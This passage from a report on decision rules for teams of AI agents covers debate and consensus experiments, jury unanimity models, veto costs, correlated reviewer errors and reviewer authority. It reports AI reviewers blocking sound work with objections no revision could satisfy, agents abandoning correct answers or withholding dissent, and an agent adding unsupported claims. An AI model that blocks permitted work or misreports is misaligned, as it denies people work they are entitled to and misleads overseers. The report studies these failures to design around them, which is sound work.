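Ruan and colleagues also prove that the answers in their system never get worse from one round to the next. The proof assumes that an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. In a test of this assumption, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 88% to 96% on GSM8K after reading solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 changed only one of its own 100 answers after reading Llama's. But these results are averages, and the proof requires the assumption to hold every time. It clearly failed in Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard, where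 agents abandoned right answers 70% of the time.

The proof that the system always reaches a decision doesn't cover the added requirement that agreement last. Agents could keep changing their answers indefinitely, so the system still needs its limit of five rounds.

### Agreement in tone

A rule that relies on agents' reports of their own agreement is sensitive to how the prompt tells them to behave. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), teams of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. The teams were three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or Terra together with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In each turn, an agent replied to a peer, rated how far it agreed with that peer's message, and restated its own answer.

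Friendly instructions told agents to seek common ground, while hostile ones told them to test each position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason. Depending on the team, agents strongly agreed with their peers in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. With no instruction about tone, the range was 64.7% to 92.4%, so these models were agreeable by default.

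The agents rarely changed their answers, holding the same option at the end of a discussion as at the start in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In one exchange, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra, under a hostile instruction, still challenged two of Inkling's reasons. Inkling accepted both corrections but kept its answer.

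Qian also secretly ordered some agents to oppose their partner's main conclusion. The partners then reported mild disagreement in 76.0% of their replies, up from 25.7% in the original discussions. But they changed their choice in only 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%.

An outside judge would only partly protect a consensus rule from this effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the replies without seeing the agents' own ratings, and its ratings matched theirs in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases. But when agents had marked a reply as leaning towards agreement, Gemini rated it as strong agreement about a quarter of the time. It would be safer to ask each agent for its current answer and compare those answers than to judge how agreeable the conversation sounds.

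### Stalls and false agreement are opposite failures

Qian's agents hardly ever changed their answers, whereas many agents in the factual debates gave in to their peers too easily. One likely reason is that a peer's answer to a factual question is evidence about the truth, even without a good argument, while a peer's preference on an opinion question gives an agent much less reason to change its own. Qian also used much newer models than most of the studies that found conformity, and nobody has separated the effect of the models from the effect of the question type.

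Stating an answer can also commit an agent to it. Qwen3.8-27B assigned a probability of 45.9% to the option it then chose before it had given an answer, and 93.0% once its answer was part of the discussion. This fits Ni and Zou's finding that two of their four models gave in to their peers far more often when the researchers hid the models' own first answers.

The figure of over 90% unchanged answers includes agents that agreed from the start, so it does not measure how often debates stalled. It does suggest that more rounds would not have settled many of the real disagreements. Qian notes that agents changed their answers when they accepted a peer's objection, and suggests giving agents different information or tools instead of ordering them to disagree.

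Agents can also reach a stable agreement on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and by the third round they had unanimously settled on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%). A system that stops as soon as everyone agrees would accept all 469 answers. This figure doesn't measure the harm done by debate, because a vote would also have got some of these questions wrong.

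*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also documents both kinds of failure. Of the agent discussions in its collection, 1,913 contained premature agreement and 834 contained answers that kept switching or stayed split. In 153, the agents appeared to agree but had never resolved a real conflict. These counts depend on which discussions the researchers collected, so they don't show that premature agreement is twice as common in general.

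A designer has to know whether a team tends to stall or to withhold dissent before trying to fix it. Telling agents to value agreement may end a stall, but it also made them withhold more dissent in hiring experiments by Mansuri and colleagues. Agents told to be critical may maintain their objections, but they can also continue debating a question that is already settled.

### Does consensus or voting give better answers?

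Kaesberg and colleagues compared consensus and voting rules on six benchmarks, using the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. Three mainly test knowledge. The other three, which they class as reasoning, are SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a text, some of which have no answer), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) and MuSR (murder mysteries). The table shows averages over the three consensus rules and over three voting rules. Scores are accuracy, except on SQuAD 2.0, where they are F1.

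| Benchmark | 8B, consensus | 8B, voting | 70B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, one agent step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.0 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 73.8 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.0 | 31.1 | 57.2 | 54.6 | 60.8 |
| GPQA | 31.0 | 29.7 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 43.6 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 69.9 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA | 58.4 | 58.6 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 78.2 |
| MuSR | 28.4 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 66.8 |

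With the 8B model, consensus scored 2.8 points higher on average than voting on the knowledge tasks, and voting scored 13.2 points higher on the reasoning tasks. The researchers therefore recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks.

That advice rests on fewer results than it seems to. Two-thirds of voting's lead over consensus on the reasoning tasks comes from MuSR, where the 8B model failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. The 70B model did follow it, and the MuSR lead disappears. Voting keeps a large lead with both models only on SQuAD 2.0. On the three knowledge tasks, the average advantage of consensus over voting shrinks to 0.7 points with the 70B model, and a single agent beats both voting and consensus on all three.

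Consensus had an advantage on SQuAD questions that the text doesn't answer, especially under unanimity. The researchers think repeated checks by several agents help catch small errors. This is a reason to consider a strict agreement rule when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

The length of the discussion also differed between the two decision rules, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Voting agents had to talk for three rounds before they voted and took 3.38 rounds on average, while consensus agents took 1.42.

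These teams rarely stalled. Even under unanimity, only 2.7% of the MMLU discussions reached the five-round limit. Here one agent drafted an answer and the next could accept or improve it, whereas in the number game every agent began with its own proposal. Starting from a single proposal probably makes agreement much easier, but it also means the first draft influences the result. When Kaesberg and colleagues had every agent write its own draft first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average, although it fell slightly under supermajority and unanimity rules.

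Too much agreement can stall a discussion. Under another voting rule, agents could approve as many answers as they liked. They often approved all of them, which produced ties, and 59% of the MMLU discussions ended without a decision.

### How unanimity can convict the innocent

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that a common defense of unanimous juries, that 12 jurors are unlikely to all make the same mistake, can fail when jurors think about when their votes matter. Under unanimity, a juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may therefore reason that if their vote matters, the other 11 must have seen evidence of guilt.

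Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and each of 12 jurors has private evidence that points to the right verdict 80% of the time. They want to convict only if guilt is at least 90% likely. If 11 jurors follow their evidence and vote to convict, the odds of guilt are 4¹¹ to 1. If the twelfth juror's evidence points to innocence, it divides these odds by 4, leaving about a million to one, so that juror should still vote to convict.

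If every juror reasons like this, however, votes to convict carry less information. The model looks for an equilibrium, in which no juror could do better by voting differently. Let s be the chance that a juror with evidence of innocence still votes to convict. Each juror then votes to convict with probability 0.8 + 0.2s if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 + 0.8s if not. A juror with evidence of innocence has no reason to prefer either vote when the odds of guilt are exactly 9 to 1:

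(0.2 / 0.8) × ((0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s))¹¹ = 9

This gives s ≈ 0.58. The chance that all 12 convict an innocent defendant is (0.2 + 0.8s)¹², and the chance that they convict a guilty one is (0.8 + 0.2s)¹². The next table compares these results with those under a rule that requires only seven votes, where jurors do best by following their own evidence.

| Rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
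|---|---|---|
| All 12 must vote to convict | 0.7% | 65% |
| 7 of 12 must vote to convict | 0.4% | 1.9% |

In this example, unanimity is worse on both counts. If jurors under unanimity simply followed their evidence, they would almost never convict an innocent person, but they would acquit 93% of the guilty.

For AI reviewers, approving a proposal that needs everyone's approval is like voting to convict. In the online shop, the data reviewer might reason that its vote only matters if both other reviewers approved, take their approval as a sign that deleting the column is safe, and drop its objection. This would be a mistake, because the others never checked whether the invoicing job uses the column. The jury model assumes that all jurors have equally good evidence, which is often untrue of specialised reviewers.

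The model also assumes that jurors share the same goal, vote at the same time without talking, and acquit whenever they are not unanimous. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) challenges the model's conclusion. The 1997 version adds either the possibility of a mistrial or limited communication among the jurors. Under fairly general conditions, jurors can then do best by voting honestly, and when they do, requiring unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other voting rule.

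Laboratory evidence supports part of the original argument. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three or six people a similar decision. When the groups had to be unanimous, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence, as the model predicts. The groups' final decisions matched the predictions less closely.

None of this shows that language models make such calculations, and conformity can produce the same false approval without any strategy. But Coughlan's reply suggests that agents who must be unanimous should share their evidence before they vote, and that a split vote should count as "undecided" instead of as a rejection, so that someone can look at the case again.

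### When to stop the discussion

The simplest stopping rule is a limit on the number of rounds. A low limit often reduces accuracy only slightly. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, accuracy stopped improving after the first exchange. But harder problems can take more rounds. The models that Ruan and colleagues measured needed an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on GSM8K and 4.1 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

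A round limit doesn't help if one agent never finishes its reply. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a workflow in which two models exchange medical diagnoses until they agree or reach the limit. Its design guarantees that the models never wait for each other forever, but it cannot guarantee that an individual model call will end, so each call needs its own time limit.

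A system can also stop a debate once further discussion changes little. Hu and colleagues counted how many of their seven judges were right on each benchmark question and estimated the distribution of the judges' accuracy after every round. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of one round and the next (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) and stopped the debates when this gap stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

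Depending on the model and benchmark, the rule stopped the debate after two to eight rounds instead of ten. Stopping early lowered accuracy by about one point in the worst case and by less than 0.7 points in all the others. But the rule only works when the correct judgements are already known, so a designer can use it on past cases to choose a round limit, but not to detect when a new dispute has settled.

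Stable answers can also be wrong. On JudgeBench, a test of how well models judge answers, the seven judges were mostly either all right or all wrong by the second round. The stopping rule saves computation in both cases, but it doesn't correct the judges when they are all wrong.

Morandi uses a sequential test, which adds up evidence after each round until there is enough to conclude whether the agents are reaching consensus. If they are not, the system can stop the discussion early and report the individual votes that agents were most confident about, so that a human can review them.

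For a single live dispute, a simpler check would be to compare the agents' answers over two consecutive rounds. If the required number of agents gave the same answer in both, the system can accept it. If the agents are split and none has changed its answer, the debate has stalled and the system can end it early. If answers are still changing, the debate can continue until it reaches the round limit.

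### What should happen when time runs out?

The default outcome can matter more than the consensus rule. In the number game, teams of sixteen reached valid agreement in a third of the runs. If a real team did as badly, most of its cases would end in the default.

The default outcome when agents can't agree also determines who gains from a stall. If an undecided proposal is rejected, a single agent can block it by refusing to agree. One panel whose agents each held a veto rejected all six proposals it received. If the proposal goes ahead, its author can get it through by waiting. If the system falls back on a majority vote, the unanimity rule only delays the majority's decision.

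Kaesberg and colleagues used the first agent's solution when a vote produced no winner in time. This is convenient in an experiment, but coming first is no evidence that a solution is correct. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote of the judges at the end of the debate. For questions with a fixed set of answers, a vote on the agents' first answers may be better, because those answers are still independent. The system has to save them before the discussion starts.

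For actions such as a database change, the default should depend on the harm from each kind of mistake. Suppose a share p of the stalled proposals are faulty. Letting a faulty one through costs H hours of work, and holding back a sound one costs D hours. Letting stalled proposals go ahead is the better default only if:

p × H < (1 − p) × D

Suppose 20% of proposals are faulty, a faulty change loses 100 hours, and a delay loses 2. Going ahead then loses 20 hours per proposal on average and waiting loses 1.6, so the shop should keep its column. For an urgent repair where a delay loses 50 hours, waiting loses 40 hours on average, so going ahead is better. The shop should estimate p, the share of proposals that are faulty, from past proposals that stalled, because these are probably faulty more often than proposals that everyone approved at once.

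## How does a blocking objection work, and what does it cost?

When any reviewer can block a proposal, fewer faults get through than when the same reviewers vote, but more sound proposals stall. The number that later resume depends on how the team answers objections, so that procedure deserves as much thought as the power to block.

### From objection to decision

An objection needs a specific reason that someone else can check. In the online shop, the reviewer could object that the monthly invoicing job on accounting's server may still read the tax-number column, and the engineer could check this with a phone call. If the reviewer says only that the deletion looks risky, the author agent has nothing to work on. It also helps if the reviewer states what would resolve the objection, such as confirmation that accounting has retired the job.

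After the author changes the proposal or rebuts the objection, the reviewer checks the response and either withdraws the objection or leaves the decision to the owner. The owner can uphold the objection, which ends the proposal in its current form, or overrule it. A limit on the number of exchanges stops the two agents from repeating themselves forever.

Some objections cannot be answered. In a pilot study of *VReAct* (2026), a system that checks an agent's work, a judge model rejected all five plans it saw because they did not guarantee that two things were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so rewriting the plans could not satisfy the judge. Because the judge was too strict, the system fell back on working without a plan. A designer can reduce this risk by refusing any objection that does not name a change or evidence that would resolve it.

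### A working example from company filings

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FilingLoop*, built most of this cycle around a real review process. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a long description of its business with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff send comments, and the company's lawyers revise the filing or explain why they won't. The researchers reconstructed 380 rounds of these reviews, nearly all for companies going public. One agent plays the SEC reviewer and another, the filer, plays the company's lawyer.

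Every comment must make a request and quote the passage it concerns, and a program checks that the quotation is genuine. The filer marks its reply as revised, explained, information requested or declined. It submits its edits separately from its letter, and the program applies an edit only if it can find exactly one place where the edit fits. The reviewer then reads the new filing and gives each comment a status:

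| Status | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The new text or a persuasive explanation deals with the comment | The comment closes |
| Unresolved | The filer could still fix something with the information it has | The comment goes back to the filer |
| Awaiting company information | Everything still missing depends on facts the filer cannot get | The comment stays on record as deferred |

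A promise to revise the filing later does not resolve a comment. "Awaiting company information" applies only when every outstanding part of a comment needs unavailable facts, so the filer cannot use one missing fact as an excuse to leave the rest unaddressed. These rules matter because 62.7% of the SEC's comments contained more than one requirement. In one case, the filer corrected the payment amounts for a purchase agreement but left out the company's reasons for withholding exact royalty rates, even though it had those reasons, and two of the five requirements remained unmet as a result.

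In FilingLoop, the exchange ends when no comment needs action or after three rounds. Nobody can overrule a comment, and a separate model grades the final documents even if comments are still open. FilingLoop therefore tests how well agents raise and answer objections, but not what happens when an objection blocks a decision.

In the best version, both agents used GPT-6.1 Sol and received written guidance drawn from earlier cases. They met 1,705 of the 6,099 requirements in the SEC's actual comments, or 28.0%. Once the reviewer had raised a concern, the agents met about three-quarters of the requirements attached to it. But 87.6% of the unmet requirements belonged to concerns the reviewer never raised. All but one of the 380 cases ran to completion, but only 19 met every requirement. A long list of resolved objections is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is sound. The grader gave no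 credit for valid concerns that SEC staff had not raised, so the reviewer may have found more real problems than its score reflects.

Answering an objection can also create a new fault. The filer made at least one harmful change, such as adding an unsupported claim, in 4.5% of the cases. A reviewer should therefore check the whole revised proposal, not just the part it objected to. The full process cost $6.63 per case, including grading, and took 74 minutes of agent time.

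### Who gets the last word?

Human engineers have long used blocking objections, and their organisations differ on who can end one. At the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source projects, a code change normally needs three votes in favour and none against. A vote against is a veto that only the person who cast it can lift, but it is invalid without a technical justification, such as a security hole or a loss of performance. Whoever proposed a vetoed change can revise and resubmit it, withdraw it, or leave it as an open issue.

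Apache limits this power in other ways. Only certain members have binding votes. Members who dislike a change but don't want to stop it can vote a fraction, such as −0.9. Nobody can veto a software release, which needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against. For some decisions, a project can also use "lazy consensus", where a proposal goes ahead if nobody objects within, for example, three days.

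At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, the chair of each working group decides whether to proceed over an objection. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains the rule of "rough consensus": a group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. If the group has properly considered a technical problem and has good reasons to accept it, the chair can proceed even if the objector still disagrees. The chair must explain the decision to the objector, who can appeal. The IETF does not require unanimity because one persistent objector could then stop all progress.

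Consensus depends on whether objections have been answered, not on how many people are on each side. Resnick imagines 100 people supporting a protocol while a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. He also imagines a small group of experts who have answered an objection, after which the objector recruits 100 colleagues to repeat it. If they have nothing to add, the chair can still go ahead. This principle is useful for AI teams because running 100 copies of an agent is easy, and their agreement may add no evidence.

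Resnick also distinguishes withdrawing an objection from answering it. An objector may run out of energy, or two people may agree to stop objecting to each other's proposals, but the group still has to deal with the technical problems. AI reviewers may be especially prone to dropping unanswered objections, since some models in the debate experiments readily gave in to peers that offered no reasons. A safer system would close an objection only when the record contains a change or a rebuttal that deals with it.

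The chair's wording also affects which objections people raise. "Is everyone OK with choice A?" invites complaints from people who would just prefer something else, while "Can anyone not live with choice A?" is more likely to bring out serious problems. A designer could put the second question in a reviewer's prompt.

For AI agents, Apache's rule for raising an objection combines well with the IETF's rule for ending one. Requiring a technical reason filters out vague objections. But a veto that only the objector can lift is dangerous when the objector is a model that may never detect its mistake, so someone else needs the authority to overrule the veto.

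### The price of a veto

Suppose 20 of every 100 proposed database changes are faulty. A reviewer objects to 80% of the faulty changes and, by mistake, to 10% of the sound ones. Three such reviewers judge independently, and any of them can block a change, so it passes only if all three approve. A faulty change has a 0.2³ = 0.8% chance of passing, and a sound one has a 0.9³ = 72.9% chance.

Under a majority rule, two approvals are enough:

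faulty changes that pass = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

sound changes that pass = 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

The table shows what this means for 100 proposals if nobody ever answers or overrules an objection.

| Rule | Faulty changes that pass | Sound changes that pass | Missed faults per 100 proposals | Sound changes blocked per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who can block | 20% | 90% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
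| Three reviewers, any can block | 0.8% | 72.9% | 0.2 | 21.7 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 10.4% | 97.2% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Three reviewers, one approval is enough | 48.8% | 99.9% | 9.8 | 0.1 |

When each of three reviewers can veto a change, they miss almost no faults, but more than half of the changes they block are sound. A majority vote among the three misses fewer faults and blocks fewer sound changes than a single reviewer, though it needs three times as many reviews.

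Compared with the majority vote, the three vetoes prevent 1.9 missed faults per 100 proposals but block 19.4 more sound changes. They are worth having only if a missed fault wastes more than about ten times as many hours as a blocked sound change. In the shop described earlier, a faulty change wastes 100 hours and a delay wastes 2, so the shop would lose 59 hours per 100 proposals with the three vetoes and 212 with the majority vote. If every proposal were an urgent repair and each delay wasted 50 hours, it would lose 1,100 hours with the vetoes and 320 with the majority vote.

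A general result from economics is that requiring more approvals stops more bad projects but also more good ones, unless the screeners never make mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a "hierarchy", where a project needs approval from every level, with a "polyarchy", where approval from any one of several independent decision makers is enough. The 1985 working version contains a short proof for two screeners. If each approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2p(1 − p), whether the project is good or bad.

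*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended this to any number of reviewers and any required number of approvals. A strict rule suits a team that receives many bad proposals, loses a lot from each one it accepts, or has reviewers who approve too easily. A majority rule is best if reviewers are as likely to reject a good proposal as to accept a bad one, and accepting every proposal unreviewed would break even on average.

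They also point out that a hierarchy can save work by passing on only what the previous level approved. If the shop's three reviewers worked one after another and stopped at the first objection, they would need about 242 reviews per 100 proposals instead of 300, with the same results. However, the author would hear about only one problem at a time.

Real reviewers may be less accurate than the ones in this example. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports on a verifier that checked an agent's finished retail tasks and rejected 61% of the faulty outcomes and 17% of the correct ones. Even so, the share of runs that ended with a faulty task passing as complete fell from 57.2% to 21.0%. The verifier was right in 84% of its rejections, partly because about 60% of the outcomes it saw were faulty. In the shop, where 20% of proposed changes are faulty, the same verifier would stop about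 12 faulty changes and 14 sound ones per 100 proposals, so most of its objections would be false. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* found that error rates also differ between models, so a designer needs figures for the reviewers the team will use.

### When reviewers share mistakes

The calculation for three vetoes assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

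The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For nine models this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the test deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But Kohli found similar numbers of effective votes on two other sets of language questions and on a test of which reply is better.

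Suppose the shop's three reviewers act as a single reviewer in 39% of cases, all giving the same verdict, and judge independently in the rest. The correlation between any two of them is then 0.39.

| Rule | Independent: faulty / sound changes that pass | Correlation of 0.39 | Always the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three can block | 0.8% / 72.9% | 8.3% / 79.6% | 20% / 90% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% / 97.2% | 14.1% / 94.4% | 20% / 90% |

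With three vetoes, ten times as many faults now get through, though fewer sound changes are blocked. Majority voting now misses more faults and blocks more sound changes. A missed fault must still be about ten times as bad as a blocked sound change for the vetoes to be worthwhile, because the two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree. But the choice of rule now matters less, and so does having three reviewers.

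Using three copies of the same model would probably make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. Replacing weak reviewers with better ones may therefore reduce errors without making the remaining errors independent.

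### When reviewers look for different things

The case for vetoes is much stronger if each reviewer has its own speciality, as in the shop. Suppose that each fault is visible to only one of the three reviewers, who catches it 80% of the time. The other two cannot see it and object only by mistake, 10% of the time. With three vetoes, the share of faulty changes that pass is:

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2%

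Under a majority rule, two reviewers who could not have seen the problem usually outvote the specialist who correctly objects, and 84.6% of the faulty changes pass. Sound changes pass as often as before under either rule. Vetoes are now worth having if a missed fault is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a blocked sound change, down from ten times.

Vetoes suit specialists in their own area, such as the data reviewer who knows about the invoicing job. A vote is better for general judgements that every reviewer is equally able to make.

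### What answers can recover

The figures so far treat every objection as final. Suppose instead that the author persuades the three independent reviewers to unblock three-quarters of the sound changes they blocked, but also talks them out of 10% of their correct blocks. Sound changes still blocked fall from 21.7 to 5.4 per 100 proposals, and missed faults rise from 0.2 to 2.1. The reviewers then miss as many faults as they would under a majority vote, and still block more sound changes.

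An author can also submit a new version after each rejection. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates how many attempts this takes when several checks must all approve. If each attempt passes with probability s, the author needs 1/s attempts on average. With the shop's three independent vetoes, s is 0.2 × 0.008 + 0.8 × 0.729 = 0.585, so the author needs 1.7 attempts on average, and only 0.3% of the accepted changes are faulty. False objections then lead to extra model calls instead of lost proposals. Stopping the checks at the first objection saves some reviews but doesn't reduce the number of attempts.

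A limit on attempts can undo much of this benefit if the system keeps the last attempt after the checks have rejected them all, a case the analysis includes. With three attempts in the shop, this would happen 7% of the time, and almost half of these changes would be faulty. The overall share of faulty changes would rise from 0.3% to 3.7%. When attempts run out, the system should leave the proposal blocked or send it to the owner, unless delay is more dangerous than a faulty change.

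These calculations also assume that every attempt has the same chance of passing, regardless of earlier failures. But an author that misunderstands the database may repeat its mistake, and a reviewer like the judge in *VReAct* may repeat an objection that no new version can satisfy. In either case, more attempts use more compute without getting the work approved.

### Six proposals at a bank

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compared several of these rules at the Spanish bank Santander. Six agents reviewed six designs for procedures that let computers agree even if some misbehave. Three agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for novelty, correct proofs and simplicity. The other three used GPT-4 and looked for robustness, sound proof methods and efficiency. All six designs had already met the hard requirements,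 including proofs of safety and liveness and an explanation of at most 500 words.

The team accepted none of the six designs when every agent had a veto, but all six when the system averaged the agents' scores and accepted any design with at least 0.6 out of 1. Averaging lets high scores from some agents make up for a serious concern from another, so no objection could block a design.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain why all six proposals were rejected. If six reviewers each independently objected to 10% of sound proposals, 53% of the proposals would pass, and the chance of all six proposals failing would be about 1%. The agents' goals conflicted. Those that checked proofs objected to efficient designs, those that checked efficiency objected to designs with clear proofs, and those that valued simplicity objected to new mechanisms. When any reviewer can block a proposal, it has to satisfy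 every reviewer's preferences as well as the requirements.

After this deadlock, the researchers asked the agents to come up with a better rule. Under the new rule, an objection counted only if it named a concrete technical problem that others could check. A design could pass only once every such objection had been withdrawn or answered with a rebuttal that the objecting agent acknowledged. The design also needed enough support, though the amount required could fall from one round to the next. The rule rejected any design that another design matched or beat on every agent's score, and any design that at least one agent scored far below its favourite. If no design had passed when the rounds ran out, the result was a rejection.

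Two designs passed under this rule. The agents then proposed changes to its settings, five of the six approved them, and a third design passed under the revised rule. The new rule therefore broke the deadlock without letting every design pass. But it changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from requiring concrete objections. An agent could still block a design by refusing to acknowledge a good rebuttal until time ran out.

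De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz ran each rule only once and counted acceptances, with no independent judgement of which designs were good. Three acceptances are not necessarily better than two, especially as the researchers had asked for a rule that accepted more. Accepting all six could have been the right decision, since every design met the hard requirements.

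## When should a reviewer's objection be binding?

How much power a reviewer should have depends on how often it corrects errors, how often it spoils sound work, and how good the proposals are before it sees them. The kind of power also matters, because a reviewer that can only block a proposal does less damage than one that can replace it with its own version.

### When corrections do more harm than good

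As with the critics in the data-cleaning experiments, revision helps only if it fixes more errors than it introduces. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) calculate the break-even point in *When Self-Verification Hurts*. They had open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters answer questions about financial reports, then check and revise their answers. If revision recovers a share f of the missing or wrong facts and damages a share d of the correct ones, it helps only when more than d / (f + d) of the required facts are missing or wrong. A general instruction to check and revise recovered 8.1% of the missing facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones, so the break-even point was about 45%. A more careful method revised only the drafts that looked faulty, pointed the model to the relevant evidence and limited what it could change. It recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%, lowering the break-even point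 to about 13%.

### Broad override and the evidence gate

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Fuad Ali compares two rules for the same reviewer. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation becomes the final decision as long as a program can read it. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation replaces the proposal only if the reviewer shows that the proposal breaks a binding requirement and that the recommendation meets it. The reviewer must copy the relevant figures into a structured record, and a program checks them against the task data.

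Ali used two benchmarks of 96 tasks, each with seven options. In the policy tasks, seven imaginary people have preferred positions, and the chosen policy must not be too far from the position of one protected person. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the best is the one closest to all seven people overall. In the portfolio tasks, a bundle of public projects must stay within a budget and cover enough of a protected group. The best bundle brings the greatest public benefit of those that meet both requirements.

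A proposal can be in one of three states:

- **Correct.** It is the best option that meets the requirements.
- **Violating.** It breaks a requirement.
- **Improvable.** It meets the requirements, but a better option exists.

Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B, reviewed every task three times, once with a proposal in each state. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in the results comes from the reviewer's authority. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the final decision was the best option under the gate than under broad override.

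| Benchmark and reviewer | Correct proposals | Violating proposals | Improvable proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policies, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the policy tasks, broad override made 85 of the 96 correct proposals worse with either reviewer, and the gate changed none. The gate's drawback is clearest on the portfolio tasks, where Mistral turned 84 of 96 improvable proposals into the best option under broad override. The gate blocked all of these improvements because the original proposals had not broken any requirement.

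The signs in the first and last columns follow from the rules, because a gate that only lets through repairs of violations can't spoil a correct proposal or improve one that already complies. The experiment measures the size of these effects, which depends heavily on the reviewer's competence. On the policy tasks, broad override ended with the best policy in only 23 of 288 cases for Qwen and 24 for Mistral, whereas picking one of the seven options at random would have been right about 41 times. The 85 spoiled proposals therefore show what happens when a reviewer that is worse than chance has full power. A capable reviewer would do much less damage.

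The gate can also block a good repair if the reviewer gets the evidence wrong. In a simpler version of the policy tasks, where only one option met the requirement, the gate prevented Qwen from spoiling eight correct proposals but blocked two valid repairs. For Mistral, it prevented five mistakes and blocked no repairs.

### The winner depends on the incoming proposals

To compare the rules over a whole stream of proposals, Ali multiplies the effect in each state by the share of proposals in that state and adds the results:

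overall effect = C × effect on correct + V × effect on violating + U × effect on improvable

C, V and U are the three shares, which add up to 1. For Qwen on the portfolio tasks, this gives 59.4 × C − 2.1 × V − 51.0 × U. The next table shows the result for three mixtures of proposals.

| Correct | Violating | Improvable | Overall effect of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | +25.0 points |
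| One third | One third | One third | +2.1 points |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | −19.1 points |

The middle result is close enough to zero that it could be due to chance. If no proposals break the requirements, the gate is better for Qwen when more than 46.2% of the proposals are correct. The threshold is 68.3% for Mistral, which is better at finding improvements. On the policy tasks, where neither model improved much, the thresholds are only 2.3% and 6.6%. A better reviewer should therefore have more freedom, but the reviewer should be more restricted when the author is better, because more of what the reviewer might change is already right.

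This calculation treats every decision other than the best one as equally bad. If breaking a requirement is much worse than missing an improvement, the gate looks better. With equal shares of the three states, the gate raised the proportion of portfolio decisions that met the requirements by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral.

Real proposals won't be split equally among correct, violating and improvable ones. When the two models wrote their own proposals for the policy tasks, Qwen produced 8 correct, 14 violating and 74 improvable ones. Broad override corrected two of Qwen's mistakes but spoiled seven of its eight correct proposals, while the gate corrected one mistake and spoiled nothing. Mistral produced only four correct proposals. Broad override spoiled all four but corrected six others, and the gate changed nothing. These shares come from one prompt on artificial tasks,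 so a designer needs to measure them for the team's own proposals.

### Letting the reviewer keep the proposal

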